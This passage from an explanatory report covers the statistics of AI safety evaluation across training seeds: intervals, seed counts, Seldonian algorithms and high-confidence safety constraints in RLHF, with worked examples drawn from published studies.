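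An extreme result also increases the SD, so no result in a set of n can be more than (n−1)/√n SDs from the mean. For five seeds the maximum is 1.79, and the bad model is 1.78 SDs above the mean. Many readers expect nearly all results to lie within two or three SDs of the mean, and may flag any that don't. A two-SD rule would never flag anything in a set of five, and a three-SD rule can't flag anything with fewer than 11 seeds.

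### Intervals for the average, the next model and most models

A confidence interval for the mean answers the question of where the average would lie if the developer could train a model with every possible seed. The usual version is the t-interval:

$$\bar x \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

The multiplier t depends on the confidence level and the number of seeds. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because the SD is estimated from only a few results. For five seeds at 95% confidence, t is 2.78, so the interval runs from −1.0% to 2.6%. These five results therefore don't show that even the average meets the 1% limit.

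Some papers use 1.96 as the multiplier regardless of the number of runs. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does so for sets of five and ten training runs. If results follow a normal distribution, the actual confidence level of these intervals is about 88% with five runs and 92% with ten. Error bars that show one SE have an even lower confidence level, 63% with five seeds, and Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting them.

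The interval for the mean shrinks towards zero width as the number of seeds grows, but the differences between models remain. Suppose the developer trains 200 models and finds 40 at each of the five rates. The SD is about 1.3 points, not much lower than before. The SE falls to 0.09 points, and the 95% interval for the mean runs from 0.62% to 0.98%. The whole interval is below the limit, yet 40 of the 200 models break the rule 3.4% of the time.

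A prediction interval is about the next model instead of the average:

$$\bar x \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1n}.$$

The 1 under the square root accounts for the next model's departure from the average, which training more models beforehand does not reduce. The 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the average. For the five models, the 95% interval runs from −3.6% to 5.2%. If the developer repeated the experiment many times, each time calculating an interval from five models and then training a sixth, the sixth model's result would fall inside that interval in 95% of the repetitions, provided the results were normally distributed.

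A tolerance bound applies to most of the models that the training method could produce. Like the bound on a violation rate, it involves two probabilities, the share of models it covers and the confidence that it covers at least that share. If the results are normally distributed across models, the bound is x̄ + ks, where k comes from a table. With five seeds, covering 90% of models with 95% confidence requires k = 3.41, which gives a bound of 5.8%.

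| Quantity | Question it answers | Result for the five models |
|---|---|---|
| SD | How much do individual models differ? | 1.46 points |
| SE | How much would the average of five models vary between experiments? | 0.65 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | What is the average over all possible seeds? | −1.0% to 2.6% |
| 95% prediction interval | What will the next model's rate be? | −3.6% to 5.2% |
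| 90% tolerance bound, 95% confidence | What rate do nine in ten models stay below? | 5.8% |

The last three results assume a normal distribution, and the negative lower ends of the intervals suggest that the assumption is wrong here. The figures still show how much the result depends on which question is being asked. A reader who wants to know whether retraining will produce another safe model needs one of the last two rows, but papers mostly report one of the first three.

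*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports results from 50 training seeds for each version of its method. It gives bootstrap intervals for the average results, and separate intervals for the probability that a model trained from a new seed will reach the second phase of the task in most test episodes. When all 50 models did so, the 95% interval for that probability was 92.9% to 100%, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as about one seed in 14.

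### High confidence from few seeds

When a judge counts violations, a much smaller δ requires only moderately more samples. With a t-interval over a handful of seeds, a much smaller δ makes the interval much wider, because the multiplier t grows quickly. The table gives the values of t.

| Seeds | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 63.66 | 636.6 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 9.92 | 31.60 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 4.60 | 8.61 |
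| 10 | 2.26 | 3.25 | 4.78 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 2.86 | 3.88 |
| very many | 1.96 | 2.58 | 3.29 |

At 99.9% confidence, the interval for the average of the five models runs from −4.8% to 6.4%. At 99.9999%, the multiplier is about 49, and the interval extends 32 points to each side of the mean. With very many seeds, the multiplier at that confidence level would be only 4.9. It is larger for five seeds because five results sometimes fall close together by chance, which makes the SD look much smaller than it is, and an interval that is almost never wrong has to allow for that. For five seeds, once δ is small, making it 10,000 times smaller makes the interval about ten times as wide.

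These multipliers also depend on the results being normally distributed. Without that assumption, the number of seeds needed for high confidence varies greatly with the quantity being estimated, and the median is the easiest to bound. Half of all possible models have a rate above the median and half below, so the range from the lowest to the highest result misses it only if every seed falls on the same side. For five seeds, the chance of that is 2 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or one in 16. The range from 0.0% to 3.4% therefore covers the median with 93.75% confidence, whatever the distribution. Each extra seed halves the chance of missing the median, so 99.9% confidence takes 11 seeds and 99.9999% takes 21. But a bound on the median doesn't limit the rates of the worse half of the models. A training method could produce a dangerous model 40% of the time and still have a very low median rate.

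The highest result can also serve as a tolerance bound. It fails to cover a share β of models only if all n seeds come from the share β with the lowest rates, which has a probability of at most β<sup>n</sup>. With five seeds, the developer can claim that 90% of models have rates no higher than 3.4%, but only with 41% confidence. At 95% confidence, it can claim this for only 55% of models. Covering 90% of models takes 29 seeds at 95% confidence and 66 at 99.9%. Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals to anyone who cares about the behaviour of each trained agent. Their example has 50 runs, slightly more than the 46 that a two-sided interval needs to cover 90% of agents at 95% confidence.

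People who want a cautious limit sometimes take the mean plus three SDs. For normal results, 99.87% of models lie below that. For other distributions, the guarantee comes from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any quantity X with mean μ and SD σ:

$$\Pr(X\ge\mu+k\sigma)\le\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

For k = 3 the right-hand side is one in ten, so the guarantee covers only 90% of models. The mean and SD alone cannot give a stronger guarantee. Suppose nine models in ten never break the rule and the tenth breaks it 8% of the time. The mean is 0.8% and the SD is 2.4 points, so the mean plus three SDs is exactly 8%, a rate that one model in ten reaches. To cover 99.9% of models with this inequality, k has to be 31.6. This assumes that the developer knows the true mean and SD, but five seeds provide only rough estimates of both.

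The average is the hardest quantity to bound without assumptions, because a rare seed with a very high rate can raise it a great deal without appearing in the sample. Hoeffding's formula applies to any independent results between 0 and 100%. With five seeds at 95% confidence, it gives an upper bound of 55.5% on the average violation rate. Patterson and colleagues had the same problem when they compared DQN with another algorithm. They needed up to 1,000 runs to distinguish the two with an interval that assumes very little about the distribution, but only 30 with the bootstrap. The bootstrap needs fewer runs because it assumes that the observed results represent the rest, which is doubtful when there are only a few of them. For the five models, it gives an interval of about 0.1% to 2.1% for the average, which lies inside the t-interval.

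### More episodes do not replace more seeds

The mean over seeds contains two kinds of error. The models really differ, and each model's rate is only an estimate from a limited number of episodes. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the true violation rate of the model from seed i, and let the evaluator test each of n models in m episodes. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{E}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{n\,m}.$$

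This is the earlier formula for prompts and repeated responses, with seeds in place of prompts. Extra episodes reduce only the second part, the sampling error within each seed.

In the example, differences between the models account for about 96% of the variance of the mean, and variation within seeds accounts for the rest. The table shows what the SE would be under other plans if the models varied as much as these five appear to.

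| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Episodes in total | SE of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.65 points |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.64 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.46 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.24 points |

Running ten times as many episodes hardly changes the SE, while doubling the number of seeds reduces it by almost a third. The last plan is the most precise for its number of episodes, but it requires training 50 models, which normally costs far more than testing them.

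An evaluator who ignores the seeds and treats all 5,000 episodes as independent gets an SE of 0.13 points, a fifth of the correct figure. The exact binomial bound from the 40 pooled violations is 1.04% at 95% confidence, so the method appears to just miss the limit, but the one-sided t-bound on the same mean is 2.2%.

The microrobot experiments by Sun and colleagues show that sampling error within a trial can be much smaller than the variation between trials. The researchers scored how well trained robots kept clear of obstacles in five trials of 10,000 simulated journeys each. In one scene, sampling error would move a trial's average score by about 0.002, but the five averages ranged from 5.80 to 5.99. The trials must have differed in something other than the choice of journeys, most likely the training run. Sun and colleagues rightly compare training methods by their averages per run.

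The formula also leaves out error from the choice of prompts. If all the models are tested on the same sample of prompts, an unusually easy sample lowers every model's rate together, and only more prompts will average that out.

Seeds matter most for claims about a training method, such as a claim that next month's retrained model will also be safe. A developer who wants to release one of the five existing models needs a bound for that model alone. The model with no violations in 1,000 episodes has a 95% upper bound of 0.30%, or 0.46% after a union-bound correction for picking it from five. The bad model does not change that figure, but it is a strong reason to test again after any retraining.

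### How many seeds researchers use

Safety researchers still often use only a few seeds. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), which studies how harmless training data can make a model misbehave, ran most of its experiments with three seeds and reported the mean. If a training method produces a badly behaved model one time in five, three seeds will produce no such model about half the time.

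Reinforcement learning researchers have debated the question for longest because their results vary so much between runs. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer showed that comparisons using five seeds can produce a false positive. They compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm, with the same settings, on a simulated running robot. The first set scored higher, and a standard test found the difference significant, with a p-value of 0.031.

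A test at the 5% significance level should find a difference one time in 20 when there is none. To measure the real error rate, Colas and colleagues repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into two random groups and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test found a false difference about 10% of the time. The t-test's error rate was closer to 5% but still somewhat above it.

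Colas and colleagues also found that SDs estimated from small samples tend to be too low, which leads researchers to plan too few runs. An SD from five runs is about 6% too low on average, and it can easily be 40% too low. In one of their examples, that larger error would lead a researcher to plan seven runs when 17 are necessary. They recommend at least 20 runs just to estimate the SD. Even when the SD is known, small differences take many runs to detect. If the SD across seeds is five percentage points and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a gain with a two-sided 5% test, a five-point gain takes about 16 seeds per method, a three-point gain about 44, and a two-point gain about 99.

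#### Ten seeds or a hundred

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a fast simulator for safe reinforcement learning, in which virtual robots earn rewards while trying to keep the cost of unsafe actions below a limit. They trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each and measured how the 95% confidence interval for the average narrowed as they added seeds. Half the interval's width, as a percentage of the average and combined across rewards and costs, fell from about 90% at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. Further seeds helped much less, so they used ten for their main results.

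Much of that fall comes from the t formula, which for normal results takes the half-width from 2.5 SDs at three seeds to 1.2 at five, and so would roughly halve the interval on any task. An interval can also be narrow by chance. On two of the tasks, it was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. On the hardest tasks, it was about 30% of the average at both 10 and 20 seeds, although doubling the number of seeds would normally cut it to about 20%. Tomilin and colleagues explain that on these tasks the robot occasionally fails to learn anything useful. Additional seeds can reveal more of these failures, which widens the interval again.

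Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, tested whether the intervals contain the true value as often as stated. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic tasks and treated the results as the truth. They then drew 1,000 artificial experiments at each of several sizes, from ten seeds to 1,000, and computed bootstrap intervals for each algorithm's combined score across the tasks. The intervals needed ten, 50 or 100 seeds per algorithm and task to reach their stated 95% coverage, depending on how the researchers weighted the tasks. Ten were enough for one weighting only because its intervals were too wide to distinguish the algorithms.

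Identifying the best algorithm took hundreds of seeds, sometimes thousands. With 100 seeds and equal weights, the intervals were still about 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Jordan and colleagues point out that highly cited papers have often used one, three or five seeds.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Tomilin and colleagues measured how wide an interval is, which doesn't show whether it contains the true average. Jordan and colleagues measured that directly, and they also wanted to rank algorithms that perform about equally well. Their standard was stricter too, because they wanted 95% confidence that all their intervals contained the true averages at once. They therefore applied the union bound to 112 pairs of algorithm and task, which raised the confidence level for each from 95% to about 99.96%. A bootstrap interval at that level depends on the extreme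 tail of the distribution, and ten seeds provide almost no information about that tail.

Computing time also limits the number of seeds. The full set of CRAX experiments takes two weeks on one high-end processor. With 100 seeds instead of ten it would take about five months, and with 1,000 almost four years. Jordan and colleagues accept that most research can't use that many seeds. They advise making weaker claims about which algorithm is best and running more experiments on why an algorithm works. Ten seeds are a reasonable compromise for the main conclusion of Tomilin and colleagues, that no method wins on every task, but would be too few to choose between two methods with similar scores.

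For safety, the more serious weakness of ten seeds is that they can miss a rare bad model. When Patterson and colleagues trained DQN to cross a simulated field of puddles, about 5% of the agents did very badly. Ten runs include none of these about 60% of the time. When that happens, the researcher overestimates the average performance and underestimates how much it varies, so the error bars don't reveal the problem. In this case about 20 runs were enough to show the real variation, and 30 to estimate the average well. The number of runs needed depends on how common the failures are, which nobody knows in advance.

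Leaving out bad runs makes the problem worse. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known comparison that had used five seeds. With 30 seeds and an added step that they found in the original code but not in the paper, they matched the reported average but got more variation between runs. They came closest to the published figures when they kept only the best five of the 30 seeds. They did this only as an experiment, and it doesn't show that the original researchers selected their seeds.

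A paper that uses only a few seeds can avoid most of these difficulties by printing every result. "0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.4%" takes little more space than "0.8 ± 1.5%", and a reader can see that one of the five models exceeded the limit.

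## What a few seeds can show about a high-probability guarantee

"This model breaks the rule less than 1% of the time" and "this training method produces a safe model 95% of the time" need different evidence. Testing the first claim requires samples of that model's behaviour, and training more models with other seeds doesn't help. For the second claim, each trained model is a single trial, so a million clean responses from one model show only that the method worked once. At 95% confidence, one success is compatible with up to 95% of seeds giving an unsafe model.

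Some training methods come with a proof that they return an unsafe model with probability at most δ. Researchers who test such a method with three or five seeds can catch a gross failure, but they can't confirm that the probability is at most δ.

### Seeds as trials

Once the evaluator defines a safe model, the formula for clean samples works with seeds in place of responses. The table shows how many seeds could still produce an unsafe model when none of the tested seeds did.

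| Seeds tested, all safe | Unsafe share at most, 95% confidence | Unsafe share at most, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.15% |

In the earlier example, one of five models had a violation rate far above the limit. The exact lower bound on the share of unsafe seeds is 1% and the upper bound is 66%, each at 95% confidence, so the developer has learned little except that unsafe seeds exist.

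These bounds cover only what varies between the trials. If every model learns from the same data and only the seed changes, the bound applies to retraining on that data. A model trained on new data could be unsafe more often.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* is a good model for reporting. In one of its tasks, an agent controls the traffic lights on a road, and a certain pattern of signals permanently worsens congestion. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers checked whether the trained agent triggered the congestion in more than half of its test episodes. When no seed did, they gave a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 7.1% for the chance that a new seed would. They also plotted every seed's final score.

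A failure rate pooled across all episodes doesn't show how the failures are spread across seeds. One of the comparison agents triggered the congestion in 41% of all its test episodes, which could mean that every seed failed 41% of the time or that 41% of the seeds always failed. Counting by seed shows that 24% of the seeds triggered it in most episodes.

The result also depends on the limit that separates success from failure. The paper's own method triggered the congestion in 2.8% of its final test episodes, although no seed did so in close to half of its episodes. Under a 1% limit, at least one of those seeds would have failed. When training stops can matter as much. In the paper's other task, agents had to learn a sequence that cures a simulated patient. For one type of agent, 39 of the 50 seeds fell from completing it at least 90% of the time to 20% or less at some point during the last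 20 of 501 checkpoints. An evaluator counting seeds should therefore fix both the limit and the stopping point in advance.

A careful report also states which population its trials represent. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested a procedure in which a language model keeps revising a system design until it passes an automatic check. The procedure succeeded in all 604 cases, which gives an exact 95% lower bound of 99.5% on the success rate. The paper limits this claim to cases drawn from the same mixture of four models. Even this limited claim may be slightly too strong. If the 604 cases were 151 prompts given to each of the four models, a claim about new prompts would rest on only 151 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.5% to about 2%.

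### When each seed's safety is itself an estimate

An evaluator has to test each trained model to judge whether it is safe, and an unsafe model may pass by luck. A claim about the method can therefore be false either because the seeds happened to produce unusually many safe models or because some unsafe models passed their tests.

Suppose the evaluator wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of seeds give a model with a violation rate above 1%. The simplest approach is to use the union bound to divide the 5% error probability between the sample of seeds and the tests of each model. With an even split, the claim about seeds requires 97.5% confidence, which takes 72 seeds. The other 2.5% is divided among the 72 models' tests, so each model must give 793 responses without a violation.

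Training usually costs much more than testing, so it makes sense to allocate nearly all of δ to the seeds. If 4.9% goes to the seeds and the remaining 0.1% is split among the tests, 59 seeds are still enough, and each model needs 1,094 clean responses.

This division gives the evaluator a valid bound for every one of the 59 models as well as for the method. An evaluator who only needs a verdict on the method can do better. Let q be the share of seeds that give an unsafe model, and let δ₁ be the largest chance that an unsafe model passes its test. A random seed then passes with probability at most 1 − q(1 − δ₁), so

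$$\Pr(\text{all } n \text{ seeds pass})\;\le\;\bigl[1-q(1-\delta_1)\bigr]^n.$$

With the ordinary 299-response test, δ₁ is 5%. If q is above 5%, the chance that 62 seeds all pass is less than 5%. The evaluator therefore needs only three more seeds than if every test were perfect, and doesn't need to correct for the number of tests.

It is harder to design a test that a good method will usually pass. A model with a true violation rate of 0.1% passes the 299-response test 74% of the time, so the chance that 62 such models all pass is less than one in 100 million. A longer test that allows a few violations solves this problem. If each model is allowed up to five violations in about 1,050 responses, an unsafe model still has at most a 5% chance of passing, and 62 models with a true violation rate of 0.1% all pass about 95% of the time.

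*PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) divides δ similarly for a robot that moves through simulated homes. A classifier looks at the camera image and stops the robot if a collision seems likely. The chance of a collision is at most the share of runs in which the robot would collide without the classifier, multiplied by the share of those dangers that the classifier misses. The paper bounds each share with a Clopper–Pearson interval at δ/2, so the product of the two bounds holds with confidence 1−δ.

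### Upper bounds averaged over seeds

A paper may compute an upper bound for each trained model and report their mean ± SD. For the five models in the earlier example, with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 34 violations in 1,000 episodes, the 95% bounds are 0.30%, 0.47%, 0.63%, 0.77% and 4.5%. The summary would be "1.3 ± 1.8%".

The SD here measures how much the bounds differ between models. It does not measure the chance that a bound is false, which is at most 5% for each bound whether the SD is large or small. If all five models had produced clean samples, every bound would be 0.30% and the summary would be "0.30 ± 0.00%". Each bound would still have up to a 5% chance of being false, even though the zero SD suggests certainty.

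The mean of the bounds also has a lower confidence level than the bounds themselves. It is sure to be at least as high as the average violation rate only if all five bounds are true, because the excess in the others may not make up for a false one. The probability that all five are true is at least 75% by the union bound, or at least 77% if the tests are independent. To claim 95% confidence for the mean by this argument, the evaluator has to compute each bound at 99% confidence, which raises the mean from 1.3% to 1.6%.

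Even then, the result applies only to the average of these five models, and the 1.04% bound from the pooled episodes is a valid and tighter bound on that average. Neither figure would reassure someone about to deploy the model with the 4.5% bound, because that model's rate could be higher than the average.

### How researchers test Seldonian algorithms

A training method can include a safety test as its last step and refuse to return a model that fails. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a general framework on this idea. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a trained model behaves unacceptably, and the algorithm has to satisfy

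$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D))\le 0\bigr)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where D is the training data and a(D) is the model that algorithm a produces from it. The data are the only source of randomness in this statement. It is therefore a requirement on the algorithm, and no single model can meet or break it.

Their algorithms split the data in two. They use one part to choose a candidate model that seems likely to perform well and pass a safety test, and the other to run that test by computing an upper bound on g for the candidate. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the user keeps the existing system. An unsafe candidate passes with probability at most δ because the test data played no part in choosing it. The method's guarantee therefore follows from one valid test per model, without repeated training.

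To check the guarantee in practice, Thomas and colleagues trained each algorithm many times, counted the share of runs that returned a model violating the constraint, and compared that share with δ.

| Task | Trials | Result for the Seldonian algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the aptitude of synthetic job applicants without favouring one group, δ = 0.05 | 200 | no violations with Hoeffding's bound, fewer than 5% with a t-bound |
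| Predicting students' grades under five definitions of fairness, δ = 0.05 | 250 | kept to all five definitions |
| Adjusting insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient | 200 | never made low blood sugar more common |

The standard algorithms did worse. In the insulin task, an algorithm whose objective penalised low blood sugar still often proposed doses that made it more common. In the grades task, two existing algorithms designed for fairness each violated at least one of the definitions.

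With no violations in 200 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5%, which is below a δ of 5%. An algorithm whose failure rate is closer to δ is harder to confirm. If it fails exactly 5% of the time, 200 trials will contain about ten failures, but the upper bound falls below 5% only if there are four or fewer. Thomas and colleagues drew their error bands with the standard error, which is zero when there are no failures, so an exact bound would have been more informative.

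The safest algorithm in the job applicant task was also the least useful with little data. It used Hoeffding's bound and needed about 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time, while the version with the t-bound needed about 10,000. Thomas and colleagues call the t-bound version "quasi-Seldonian" because it relies on reasonable assumptions that are not strictly true, in this case that an average is normally distributed.

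They also point out that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" trivially meets the requirement. As with the imagined assessor's systems, the guarantee covers all runs, so the share of unsafe models among those that users receive can be far larger than δ.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares a high-probability guarantee with its own, which limits the expected risk, and concludes that neither is always stronger. Suppose a method returns a model with a violation rate above 1% at most 5% of the time. Its average violation rate could still be almost 6%, if those bad models always break the rule. A method with an average rate of 1% could return a model with a 10% rate one time in ten. The paper's method can also make an existing unsafe model usable by rejecting some of its outputs, whereas a Seldonian algorithm's guarantee covers only the models that the algorithm returns.

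### Safety constraints in language model training

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the Seldonian approach to language models. They train one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. They then train the language model to be helpful under a deliberately strict limit on the average harm score. They test the language model on held-out prompts and return it only if a t-bound on its average harm score is within the real limit.

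To measure the failure rate, they set δ to 0.1 and ran 30 trials with the smallest of their three language models, each using 1,000 training examples resampled from their data. They report a failure rate of 0 "with a standard deviation of 0". The standard deviation adds no information, but 30 trials without a failure are just enough to show a failure rate below δ with 95% confidence. The upper bound is 9.5%, and 29 trials would have been enough to get below 10%.

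Two features of the experiment weaken this evidence. The resampled training sets all came from the same collection, so the trials varied less than if each had used new data. Every candidate also passed the safety test, and none turned out to be unsafe, so the result gives no information about how often the test would pass an unsafe one.

In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained a larger model once under each of five increasingly strict limits. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method with no such guarantee, missed the two strictest. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one trial per limit is too few to establish a failure rate. Even the five successes together are compatible with an average failure rate of 45%. The comparison is also weak, because if two equally reliable methods got different results on two limits, the same method would do better on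 both half the time.

The guarantee limits an average harm score, which is different from the share of harmful responses. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that the average can stay within its limit while a sizeable share of cases go badly wrong. For instance, if the limit on average deterioration is 0.1, up to 9% of cases could deteriorate by 1.1 as long as the others stay the same.

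They study how to keep a model safe during fine-tuning. Their method limits the share of safety examples on which the model becomes clearly less likely to give the safe reply. They set this limit at 5% and call it α. It is a target rate, written ε in this report, although other papers use α for the confidence parameter.

Entesari and Fazlyab's method has no confidence level. The limit applies to a fixed set of 5,000 examples, not to new prompts, and the program estimates the share from small batches during training. They note that noise in these estimates can lead to violations, and suggest a safety margin. They fine-tune with three seeds and report the mean and standard deviation. Three seeds can reveal a large difference between methods, but even if all three met a limit, up to 63% of seeds could still fail it, at 95% confidence.

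### What repeated trials add to a proof

One can object that a proved bound needs no empirical confirmation, because it holds however few seeds the researchers ran, as long as the assumptions are true and the program is correct. For a very small δ, a proof is also the only option, since confirming a failure rate of at most one in a million would take about three million training runs without a failure.

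Park and colleagues' experiments show how little an ordinary test reveals about δ. Besides the robot, they studied an image classifier that uses a fast network when it is confident and a slow, more accurate one otherwise. The classifier's error rate may exceed that of the slow network alone by at most two percentage points. They used 20,000 labelled images to set the point at which the classifier switches networks, and the guarantee holds with probability 1−δ over the choice of those images.

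At δ = 10⁻³, the slow network was wrong on 22.3% of test images. The combined system was wrong on 23.3%, one percentage point below the limit of 24.3%, and used about a third less computation. A version that used plain estimates instead of confidence bounds was wrong on 24.5%, exceeding the limit.

When Park and colleagues lowered δ from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁴, both systems became more cautious. The classifier's error rate ended further below its limit, and the robot's safety rate further above its target. The change is modest because making δ 1,000 times smaller only about doubles the width of the classifier's confidence intervals. The plots show how much a smaller δ reduces performance, but testing whether the stated probability is right would require repeating the whole procedure with new calibration data and counting failures. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most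 δ would take 29 repetitions without a failure at δ = 10⁻¹ and 29,956 at δ = 10⁻⁴.

Repeated trials are still worth running because they test the assumptions and the code. Suppose a safety test applies a t-bound to 100 responses labeled 0 or 1, with a target violation rate of 1%. A model with a violation rate of 1.5% produces no violations 22% of the time. The t-bound is then zero, as it would be with the normal approximation, and the model passes. Even if the test's stated error probability were one in a million, 20 trials with this model would almost certainly expose the problem. Chittepu and colleagues avoid this failure by using continuous scores and large samples. Their proof still assumes normally distributed averages, though they note that they could use Hoeffding's inequality instead if the scores are bounded.

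A programming error can do as much damage. If the code uses the same data to choose a model and to test it, the failure rate may rise from 5% to 50%, and five trials would then include at least one failure 97% of the time. An error that raises the rate only to 10% takes well over 100 trials to detect reliably.

Many of these trials don't require any training. An evaluator can take a large pool of labelled responses with a known violation rate, draw thousands of small samples from it, and count how often the program's bound falls below that rate. This can reveal a wrong formula or an incorrectly split δ with little compute. The trials are most informative when the pool's violation rate is just above the target, because a very safe model would pass even a broken test.

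Repeating a trial can't test an assumption that all the trials share. The guarantee of Chittepu and colleagues requires that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the data, and they warn that people may reword harmful requests to avoid detection. If all the trials draw on the same prompts and the same model for scoring harm, their results will agree even when the prompts differ from what users send and the model scores harm incorrectly.
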